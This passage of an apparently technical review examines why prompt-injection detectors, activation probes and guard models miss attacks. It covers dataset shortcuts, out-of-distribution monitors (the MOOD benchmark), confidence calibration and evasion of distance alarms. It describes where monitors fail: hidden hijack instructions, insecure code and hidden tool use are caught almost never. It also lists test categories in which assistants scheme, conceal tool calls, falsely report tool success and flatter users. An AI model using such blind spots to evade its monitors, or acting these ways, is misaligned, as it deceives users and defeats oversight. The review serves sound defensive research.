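PIGuard's architecture may also contribute to the effect of form. A plausible weakness is that it gives one score to the whole output, so the records around an attack affect that score. A detector that scored short passages separately would receive each attack in a form closer to its training examples. PIGuard also reads at most 512 tokens, so it cannot detect an attack that comes later in a long output. This limit cannot explain most of its misses, because it flagged nearly three quarters of the same outputs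 at the default threshold. Running PIGuard on the attack sentences alone would help show whether it needs new training data or a different way of reading long inputs.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test avoids comparing unlike detectors, because it trains the same design on slightly different data each time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this test to probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. The probes had to recognise prompt injections, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), openly harmful requests and attempts to extract a password. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Fomin merged two of the datasets for testing, leaving 17.

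In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher mixes all the prompts, splits them into five parts, and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 this way. When Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, the AUROC over all the datasets was 0.912. On three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

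Part of the drop may come from combining scores from 17 separately trained probes into one ranking to calculate the overall AUROC. Those scores need not be comparable. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. A probe that ranks attacks correctly within its own dataset can still lower the overall AUROC if it scores everything in that dataset low. Among the six datasets with both classes, the separate AUROCs ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard, so some probes transferred well and others ranked poorly even within one dataset.

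### Dataset shortcuts and the retention metric

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can classify many training examples correctly by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. For example, every prompt in Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password, follows the same harmless standing instructions to the model, and a probe can learn to treat those instructions as a sign of attack. A feature that predicts the label only because of how the datasets were put together is called a dataset shortcut. The outer parts of web requests were also dataset shortcuts in the benchmark that Kisielewicz and colleagues examined.

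There is plenty of information for such shortcuts. A separate classifier could name a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the activations that the probe reads. To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play or emails. Let wⱼ be a linear probe's coefficient, or weight, for feature j. Fomin trained the probe again without each dataset i in turn and recorded the new coefficient, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. The retention of a feature is the smallest share of its original coefficient that remains:

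rⱼ = minᵢ [wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ]

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 4. If leaving out each of three datasets in turn gives coefficients of 3.8, 3.6 and 0.4, the feature's retention is 0.4/4 = 0.1, so most of its weight comes from the third dataset. A negative retention means the coefficient changed sign. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts.

Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts by this definition. Eight were about as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so a simple count would have made them look like real signs of attack. The total would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

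A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains password extraction, a feature that correctly recognises it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap and the small dataset merged with it are the only two devoted to such attacks, and Mosscap accounted for 6 of the 14 shortcuts, more than any other dataset. Some of these features may respond to the shared instructions and others to the attack. The coefficients alone are not enough to tell which, because the training data contain no harmless prompts with the same instructions.

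Fomin also removed all 14 features and retrained the probe. The average AUROC on held-out datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had caused the poor generalisation, removing them should have raised the AUROC. Other features apparently carry much the same information, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the poor generalisation.

### Remedies that did not help

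Fomin tried seven ways of making the probes less dependent on particular datasets. The table shows how much each changed the overall result on datasets left out of training.

| Remedy | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
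| The same, in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points on average. The original 16 directions accounted for 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Fomin infers that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing one kind of information damages the other.

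A coverage gap would also make all seven remedies fail, for a simpler reason. They reweight, balance or discard information already in the training set, and none adds examples of the missing kind. Their failure is evidence against an easily removable shortcut but not against a lack of suitable data.

### Whether a shortcut is a coverage gap

Suppose a filter is trained only on harmless emails and malicious tool outputs. It may learn the shortcut of passing emails and flagging tool outputs, and would then miss an attack inside an email. Adding malicious emails to the training set would probably fix this. By the definition used so far, the miss comes from a coverage gap, but the training set contains both emails and attacks and lacks the combination of the two. Adding more harmless emails and malicious tool outputs would not fill this gap and might strengthen the shortcut.

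To find a gap of this kind, a researcher would have to measure the malicious email's distance from the training examples labeled as injections. Distance from the training data as a whole would not reveal the gap, because the email may lie close to thousands of harmless ones.

Adding training data can raise accuracy without filling a gap in coverage. Fomin's probe classified 79.4% of Mosscap prompts correctly when the dataset was left out of training and 99.5% when training included other prompts from it. But every Mosscap prompt is malicious, so the probe could have improved by learning to flag anything with Mosscap's standing instructions. The Jayavibhav dataset gives better evidence of a real gap, because about half of its prompts are harmless and recognising the dataset does not reveal the label. The probe's accuracy on it rose from 69.1% to 94.5%, although the two figures come from different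 samples and the harmless prompts may have recognisable features of their own.

Leaving whole categories of attack out of training shows how narrow a "kind" of input can be. When Fomin left out one of the two datasets of openly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes caught 71.1% of these requests, but they caught only 44.6% when both were missing. Training on one dataset therefore helped the probes catch requests from the other. For the three datasets of indirect injections, accuracy barely changed, from 62.3% when one was missing to 61.6% when all three were. Training on injections in emails and code did little to help the probes with injections in tool outputs, or the reverse, much as Liu's account of input form would predict. Removing the other two injection datasets raised accuracy on LLMail by 9.9 points.

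The missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because its effect depends partly on which representation the classifier reads. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, trained on the same datasets, caught none. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that read one layer's raw activations caught 28.7%, and a probe that read sparse-autoencoder features of the same layer caught 100%, with fewer false alarms overall on the harmless datasets. These figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so some of the variation may reflect an overall shift in scores.

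### Probes trained on a single source of attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied an extreme case of the shortcut problem. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests using one malicious and one harmless dataset, so a probe could get every training label right by identifying the dataset. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was between 98.8% and 100% for seven language models, but the probes caught only between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

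Greater variety in the training data seems to help. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8%. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 29.0%, and Fomin's caught 42.8%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers, and Fomin's probe had been trained on HarmBench when it was tested on AdvBench.

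To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. A request for instructions on making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless requests to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes recognise instructional phrasing and certain trigger words instead of harmful meaning. This conclusion is supported by simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases, which were 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets.

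That conclusion fits the data, but the probes had little chance to learn anything else. Their training set lacked the same combination, since it contained no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Phrasing may also explain the misses on AdvBench and HarmBench. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and one of the two malicious datasets consisted of forbidden questions. AdvBench mostly contains instructions, so its requests may have resembled the harmless class in form. On every language model, probes trained on the forbidden questions had lower recall on AdvBench than probes trained on the other malicious dataset. If phrasing explains the misses, the missed requests should lie close to the harmless training examples, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

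Changing the probes' design did little to help. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23.3% and 46.0% of AdvBench, and a small neural network misclassified the rewritten requests about as often as a linear probe. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a request was harmful, the models correctly identified at least 96.5% of the requests in both AdvBench and HarmBench, so they can make the distinction. But asking the question changes the input and therefore the activations. The activations available to the probes may not have contained the answer in a form that a linear rule could use.

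### Public prompts and newly written ones

A guard model is trained to label conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The new prompts put harmful requests into professional contexts, such as academic research or a company's security review. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that developers may have trained on the public benchmarks.

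Accuracy exaggerates the problem for some models because the two groups contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard model that passes almost everything does well on harmless prompts, so it looks much better on the public group. The published totals allow an estimate of recall on harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each model labelled correctly.

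| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard missed far more of the new attacks. LlamaGuard's accuracy halved, but its recall hardly changed, and Granite-Guardian's recall was also about the same in both groups. Young's statement that all the models deteriorated on new prompts is true of accuracy but not clearly of recall.

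Young acknowledges that the results cannot show whether Qwen3Guard's recall fell because it had memorised the public benchmarks or because the new prompts use an unfamiliar style of attack. The new prompts may also be harder, since their author designed them to hide harmful intent. One example asks, "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" An ordinary user could send the same question, and no classifier that reads only the question could separate the two cases, whatever its training data. A fairer test would also include new prompts written in the style of the public ones. Memorisation would be the likely problem if Qwen3Guard missed those, and the unfamiliar style if it caught them.

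### Adding harmless examples

*PIDS-Bench* tests a coverage gap more directly than an audit does, by adding examples and retraining the detectors. The detectors often flagged harmless prompts about security, such as a request for help writing instructions that resist attack. The researchers added 419 such prompts to the training set and measured false alarms on two groups of new prompts. They wrote one group themselves, in a style similar to the added examples, and took the other from public collections of conversations and instructions.

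| Detector | Similar prompts, before | After | Public prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added examples removed nearly all false alarms on prompts that resembled them but few on other prompts, where the false-alarm rate fell from 46.1% to 39.0%. That fall was not statistically clear across five training runs. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no systematic difference to results on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on prompts like the new training examples would wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

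The results on prompts similar to the added examples are consistent with a coverage gap. The results on public prompts are ambiguous because the researchers did not add examples that matched them. Before the additions, DeBERTa wrongly flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS, a collection absent from its training data, but only 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly, which had both supplied paraphrased training examples. These rates suggest that coverage matters, although Dolly had a lower rate than OpenAssistant despite supplying fewer examples. A prompt's style mattered more than its source. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public prompts with explicit instruction-like phrasing and 24.7% of the rest.

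DistilBERT caught an average of 43.5% of the code attacks in the same benchmark, with large differences between training runs. The word-frequency detector caught 91.6% after training on the same examples, so DistilBERT's poor recall depended on its design as well as on the data. Code attacks may have been rare in training, but if so, that rarity harmed DistilBERT more than the word-frequency detector.

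### Coverage without a measured distance

None of these experiments measures the embedding distance between missed attacks and the nearest positive training examples. The researchers instead infer coverage from lists of training data, benchmarks left out of training, or the effect of adding new examples.

Fomin comes closest to testing whether distance explains which prompts a detector misses. Prompts from the same dataset had more similar activations than prompts from different datasets (an average similarity of 0.751 against 0.662), but this comparison of whole datasets does not show which prompts the probe missed. Fomin also tried a classifier that assigns each prompt to the class with the nearer mean, using Mahalanobis distance. Its accuracy on held-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary probe, and on LLMail it was 34.0%, compared with 71.4%. A single mean represents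 such a varied class of attacks poorly, so distance to the nearest training example could give different results. Wang and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions and saw unfamiliar prompts form separate clusters. They reported no distances, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

PIGuard would be a good subject for the missing measurement because its training data are public. It also caught about half of the attacks that Liu placed in τ-bench, so there are large groups of caught and missed attacks, all in the same form, for the comparison that the cough study lacked.

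## Using distance to catch what a safety classifier misses

If a safety classifier's misses lie far from its training data, an alarm that flags distant inputs should catch many of them, including attacks nobody anticipated. Two studies from 2026 tested this on language models. In one, the alarm raised average recall from 39% to 45%. The other reported almost perfect detection on several benchmarks, but its test data and comparisons made high scores much easier to get.

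### Combining a guard model with an OOD detector

A guard model judges whether a conversation is unsafe, and an OOD detector judges how unfamiliar it is. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined the two in a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

The weight λ is needed partly because the distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores were much smaller.

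They set the threshold on 2,160 safe conversations of the same kind as the training data, so that 1% of them, about 22, scored above it. They then chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Neither step used unfamiliar failures, because a developer preparing for an unforeseen failure has no examples of it.

In a weighted sum, if the guard model is confident that a conversation is safe, its score can outweigh a large distance. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 6, and a conversation has a distance of 90, which adds 9 to the total. With a guard model score of −1, the total is 8 and the system flags the conversation, but with a score of −5, the total is 4 and the conversation passes, even though it is just as unfamiliar.

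### A training set without seven kinds of failure

Published guard models have learned from so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure they have never seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, had a language model write responses with varying levels of harmful intent, and had another model score the harm. The resulting 85,164 labelled conversations leave out seven kinds of failure, which serve as test sets. The whole benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. In the seven test sets, the assistant does the following:

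- **Jailbreaks:** answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for instance with a cipher.
- **Missing tools:** claims that a failed or impossible tool call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use:** makes a call that the user did not ask for, such as emailing their data to a stranger, and conceals it.
- **Insecure code:** writes code with a security flaw.
- **Scheming:** plans in its visible reasoning to harm the user and avoid detection.
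- **Extreme sycophancy:** flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe.
- **Controlling:** steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

The last three sets use prompts from the same source as the training data, so only the responses are unfamiliar.

To check whether the failures had leaked into the guard model's training data, the researchers gave a language model a description of each failure and asked whether sampled conversations matched it. At least 92.8% of each test set matched, compared with 0.3% to 7.8% of the training data. They attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judging model. The 7.8% figure was for controlling behaviour, which the guard model also caught far more often than any other failure. If some of those matches were real, the guard model's training data included examples of that failure.

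### Four detectors and their results

Feng and colleagues tested four kinds of OOD detector:

- **Ensemble:** five guard models score the conversation, and the highest score counts. Disagreement among them should push that score up on unfamiliar inputs.
- **Perplexity:** a language model trained on the safe conversations measures how poorly it predicts each token, on average.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** the detector measures how far the guard model's last-layer embedding lies from the safe training conversations.
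- **Instruction-tuned model:** a model with no special safety training reads a set of rules and states how uncertain it is that the conversation complies with them.

The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
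| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |
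| Average without the familiar set | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

The published rise in recall from 39% to 45% comes from averages that include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall was lower but rose by a similar amount, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The other two detectors helped less. The ensemble lowered the published average to 37.1% because its five members gave very similar scores. Adding the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty raised it to 41.2%.

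Perplexity worked for detecting sycophancy because flattering language appears throughout the response. In a conversation with a false claim about a tool call, only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them.

### How much the alarm is worth

A developer could get a similar improvement by tolerating more false alarms. The guard model alone reached an average recall of 44.1% with the false-positive limit at 2% instead of 1%. In the same comparison, the guard model with both detectors reached 44.8% at the 1% limit, slightly below the 45.7% that Feng and colleagues report elsewhere. The benefit also depends on the limit. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 1.2 points at a 0.5% false-positive rate and by 12.2 points at 2%.

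The result also depends on the embedding. Feng and colleagues tried six versions of the Mahalanobis detector, pairing either the original language model or the trained guard model with each of three ways of pooling the tokens. Five versions had average recalls between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model alone. The sixth, which used the guard model's embedding of the last token, reached 44.8%. They explain that training concentrates safety information in that token. But they compared the versions on the unfamiliar test sets, which a developer facing unforeseen failures could not do.

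They also claim that a small guard model with OOD detection outperforms one 20 times larger without it. This is narrowly true of the Qwen2.5 models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model with both detectors averaged 36.7% and the 32-billion-parameter model alone averaged 36.0%. In the Gemma 2 family, the smallest model with both detectors reached 34.8%, well below the largest model's 40.4% without them, even though the largest is only about 13 times its size. The researchers suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, but poor training should have made it easier to beat.

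### What the modest gain says about distance

On average, the guard model missed 68.7% of the unfamiliar failures on its own and 60.8% with both detectors. Adding the detectors therefore removed about 11% of the misses.

These remaining misses may still be far from the training data. The alarm may have ranked some as unfamiliar without raising their combined score above the threshold. Mahalanobis distance also relies on a single mean, which may summarise the safe training conversations poorly. Feng and colleagues also note that a model can collapse distinctions that did not matter in training. No distance in the guard model's own embedding could reveal the resulting representation overlap.

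The researchers projected the embeddings of their largest Qwen guard model onto two dimensions to see where the test sets lay. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The tool and code failures lay farthest from this line, and the researchers report that the alarm helped most there, which is true only in relative terms. Recall on hidden tool use rose from 0.0% to 0.4%, which counts as an infinite increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose by 22 percentage points. Lying far from the familiar data in the two-dimensional plot was therefore not enough to trigger the alarm.

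The largest gains came from more varied training data. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Training on more varied data also did better on each of the other five language models. Unlike the alarm, this approach requires labelled examples of other failures.

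Some of this gain came from similarities between the test sets, such as the two kinds of deception about tools. To separate that from the effect of variety, Feng and colleagues also trained six guard models, each on one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. On scheming, the six models together caught 58.4%, while a single model trained on all six extra failures caught 81.6%, so variety seems to have helped. On jailbreaks, the six models did better (68.6% against 61.2%), though combining models this way can also raise more false alarms. Detection of insecure code stayed at 1.9% even after training on every other failure.

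These results suggest that many of the misses come from gaps in the training data, even though distance is a poor way to find them. A direct test would be to train the guard model on part of the test set where a failure occurred and measure recall on the rest, but the published results do not include this test. They also do not compare the distances of caught and missed conversations within the same test set.

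### False alarms on harmless Swahili

An OOD detector cannot distinguish a new kind of harm from a new kind of harmless conversation. To measure how many false alarms this causes, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance.

The same Mahalanobis combination caught only 1.8% of the insecure code. The guard model alone flagged neither group, so the difference probably comes from the distance measure. In this embedding, a harmless change of language looks far more unusual than a security flaw.

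The 1% false-positive rate therefore applies only to familiar traffic. If 5% of harmless conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the system would flag 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 98.4%, or about 5.9%, of all harmless conversations.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut false alarms on Swahili to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. Twenty examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction. Suppose we add m examples, all at the same distant point, to n ordinary ones that hardly vary in that direction. The new standard deviation is about √(m/n) times the distance to the point, so the added examples lie only about √(n/m) standard deviations away, however distant the point is. With n = 40,000 and m = 20, that is about 45 standard deviations.

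The wider spread also applies to harmful conversations, so the correction would make an attack in Swahili look less distant. The test sets contain no attacks in Swahili.

### Trust the Typical: modelling safe text only

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guard model with T3, a detector trained only on about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. T3 treats anything atypical as a potential threat, so it needs no examples of attacks.

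T3 uses neighbourhoods instead of a single distance. Around each safe reference text, it draws a ball just large enough to contain the text's k nearest neighbours among the other reference texts. Around each text in the batch being tested, it draws a ball just large enough to contain that text's k nearest neighbours in the same batch. It then computes four statistics for each test text:

- **Precision:** 1 if the test text lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
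- **Density:** the number of reference balls that contain the test text, divided by k times the number of reference texts.
- **Recall:** the share of reference texts inside the test text's own ball. This has nothing to do with the share of attacks caught.
- **Coverage:** 1 if the test text's ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

The size of each reference ball depends on how densely the safe texts around it are packed. A test text 0.3 away from its nearest reference text is outside that text's ball if the radius is 0.1, but inside if it is 0.5. T3 computes the four statistics in three embedding spaces, which gives 12 numbers per text. Another model, fitted only to safe texts, scores how unusual those 12 numbers are.

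Ganguly and colleagues define their error rate as the share of safe texts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. However, their figures fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful texts missed when the threshold passes 95% of safe ones. For example, they report a rate of 4.35% in a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe texts, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe texts. The table therefore treats their figures as miss rates at a 5% false-positive rate, which is five times the false-positive rate in the main MOOD results. It compares one version of T3 with DuoGuard, a small guard model.

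| Benchmark | T3, AUROC | DuoGuard, AUROC | T3, miss rate | DuoGuard, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 0.827 | 2.0% | 75.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 0.824 | 17.3% | 93.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 0.801 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.853 | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.842 | 87.6% | 78.1% |
| OR-Bench (safe prompts that models often refuse, and toxic ones) | 0.934 | 0.931 | 25.2% | 43.5% |

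### Why T3's scores are so high

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. The safe texts were instructions and questions to an assistant, while the harmful texts in OffensEval were social media posts. A detector can separate the two groups by form without recognising harm, much as probes learned to recognise datasets in the training-data audits.

T3 did worse when the safe and harmful text came from the same collection. On HH-RLHF, its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. That test was unusually hard because the supposedly safe responses also contained profanity and often differed from the harmful ones by only a few words. OR-Bench, which also includes both safe and toxic prompts, is a fairer test. T3 ranked its prompts about as well as DuoGuard did, and Llama Guard had a lower miss rate than T3 (14.8%).

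T3 also benefits when a batch contains many similar harmful texts. Suppose half of a batch is offensive posts from one benchmark. Each post has close neighbours among the others, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe reference text. If the same post arrived among ordinary requests, its ball would need to be larger to reach them and might contain many safe reference texts. The post's score therefore depends on what else is in the batch, and a real filter will seldom receive hundreds of similar harmful texts together.

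This effect accounts for most of T3's advantage. Ganguly and colleagues tested the statistics separately on four benchmarks. T3's miss rate was 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which compare a text with the safe reference data, and 0.1% to 3.9% with only recall and coverage, which also depend on the batch. They also ran T3 in a more realistic setting, on batches of 32 inside software that serves a language model, but reported only its speed there, not its accuracy.

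The comparison also put some guard models at a disadvantage. Ganguly and colleagues converted Llama Guard's verdicts into a few fixed numbers, such as 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe". With so few possible scores, there may be no threshold that passes close to 95% of safe texts without passing everything, and Llama Guard's miss rate on OffensEval was 100%. When they used the model's underlying probabilities instead, the miss rate fell to 70.0%. Their headline comparison on OffensEval is with DuoGuard, which missed 75.2%, although Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, missed 51.7%. Perspective API also did slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments, another toxicity benchmark.

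Plain distance from safe text did badly in the same study. On six benchmarks of harmful requests, kNN distance had an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.67, and below 0.5 on four of them. On those four, a harmful request usually lay closer to the safe reference data than a new safe text did. Many of these requests are short, ordinary-looking instructions, so their form may be typical even though their content is harmful.

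T3 also detected toxic prompts in 14 languages, with an AUROC of about 0.98 in each. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content looks atypical in any language. But they don't report false-alarm rates for harmless prompts in each language, and the Swahili result shows how important those could be.

### The classifier's own confidence

Distance is useful only if it adds to what the classifier's score already shows. In Gogulapati's image experiment, adding distance to confidence did not help, but the test images came from the same source as the training images. Confidence may be less reliable on a new kind of attack.

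Biswas (2026) tested this on four prompt-injection detectors in *Confidently Wrong*. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and kept it fixed while changing the kind of attack. The hardest kind to detect was a hijack, in which an instruction hidden in an email or table, such as an order to reply in code, changes the model's behaviour without containing anything harmful. One detector was Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model asked whether the text contained an injection.

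| Detector | Hijacks missed | AUROC | Average attack probability given to hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 69.3% | 0.424 | 15.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.3% | 0.625 | 0.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 96.7% | 0.585 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 0.909 | 0.8% |

If a system sent only uncertain cases for review, say those with an attack probability between 20% and 80%, reviewers would therefore see few of these hijacks. Many of the missed attacks also worked. Biswas gave hijacks and other hidden instructions to an undefended language model, and for each of the first three detectors, between 38% and 44% of the attacks it had missed succeeded.

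Biswas's main measure, severity, makes the finding look more uniform than it is. Severity is the average probability of being harmless that a detector assigns to missed attacks. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. But the three specialised detectors had thresholds of 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity must exceed 0.97 for all three. The same average over all hijacks, caught or missed, is better evidence because it does not depend on the threshold.

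A standard calibration check can miss the problem. Calibration error measures how far a model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The larger Prompt Guard's calibration error on hidden scams and misinformation was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so they could add at most 60/838, or about 0.07, to the overall figure.

A low probability can still help identify a hijack if harmless texts score even lower. Qwen2.5-7B ranked hijacks above harmless documents with an AUROC of 0.909, yet missed 80.5% of the hijacks at the fixed threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents rather than the intended 1%, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more hijacks while still flagging few harmless documents. Changing the threshold would not help ProtectAI-v2 much, because it ranked hijacks slightly below harmless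 documents on average.

Biswas did not measure distance, so it is unclear whether a distance alarm would have caught these attacks. MOOD offers indirect evidence, because adding distance to the guard model's score helped there but not in Gogulapati's experiment. This difference suggests that distance adds information mainly when the inputs are unfamiliar.

### A second model that predicts errors

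Another option is to train a second model on the guard model's past mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes such models, built for companies that cannot let staff read users' messages. The second model receives a text and the guard model's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. The researchers ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 datasets.

They tried GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, smaller language models trained for the task, and a small neural network that reads an embedding of the text. The table shows each guard model's accuracy, how often the second model correctly judged whether it was right, and the share of its errors that the second model caught. For GPT-5.4, the table shows the most accurate of three prompting methods.

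| Guard model | Its accuracy | GPT-5.4, accuracy | GPT-5.4, errors found | Embedding network, accuracy | Embedding network, errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 60.8% | 70.6% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 62.0% | 70.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4's results may be weak evidence of how well it can predict errors. With only two labels, calling a verdict wrong means giving the text the opposite label, so GPT-5.4 was in effect classifying the text again. Its accuracy was fairly similar across guard models, as one would expect if it relied mostly on its own judgement of the text. Comparing this accuracy with its accuracy when labelling the texts directly would show whether the guard model's verdict helped.

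The embedding network is closer to a distance alarm because it uses a text's position in an embedding space. It learns from labelled mistakes which regions are unreliable, regardless of distance. It ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.71, while distance reached only 0.593 in the test on vulnerable code. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but position may predict errors better than distance alone.

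A second model can have coverage gaps too, since it learns from known data. None of the GPT-5.4 methods improved on simply trusting Granite Guardian for the email injections in LLMail. The second models' probabilities were also unreliable on new datasets. Phi-4, the best of the smaller language models, gave probabilities that differed from the actual accuracy by 21 to 23 percentage points on average.

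The second models were more useful for ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be correct. Faulkner and colleagues accepted only the highest-ranked verdicts. With the best second model for each guard model, they could accept between 23.8% and 36.1% of verdicts while keeping the error rate among those to at most 10%. The rest would need to be checked by a stronger classifier or, where privacy rules allow, a person.

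### When the attacker knows about the alarm

An attacker who knows that a system uses distance can look for inputs that seem both harmless and familiar. In a 2026 image study, inputs optimized to evade the detector no longer looked distant. Melis and colleagues similarly found that larger alterations got past their robot's distance rule.

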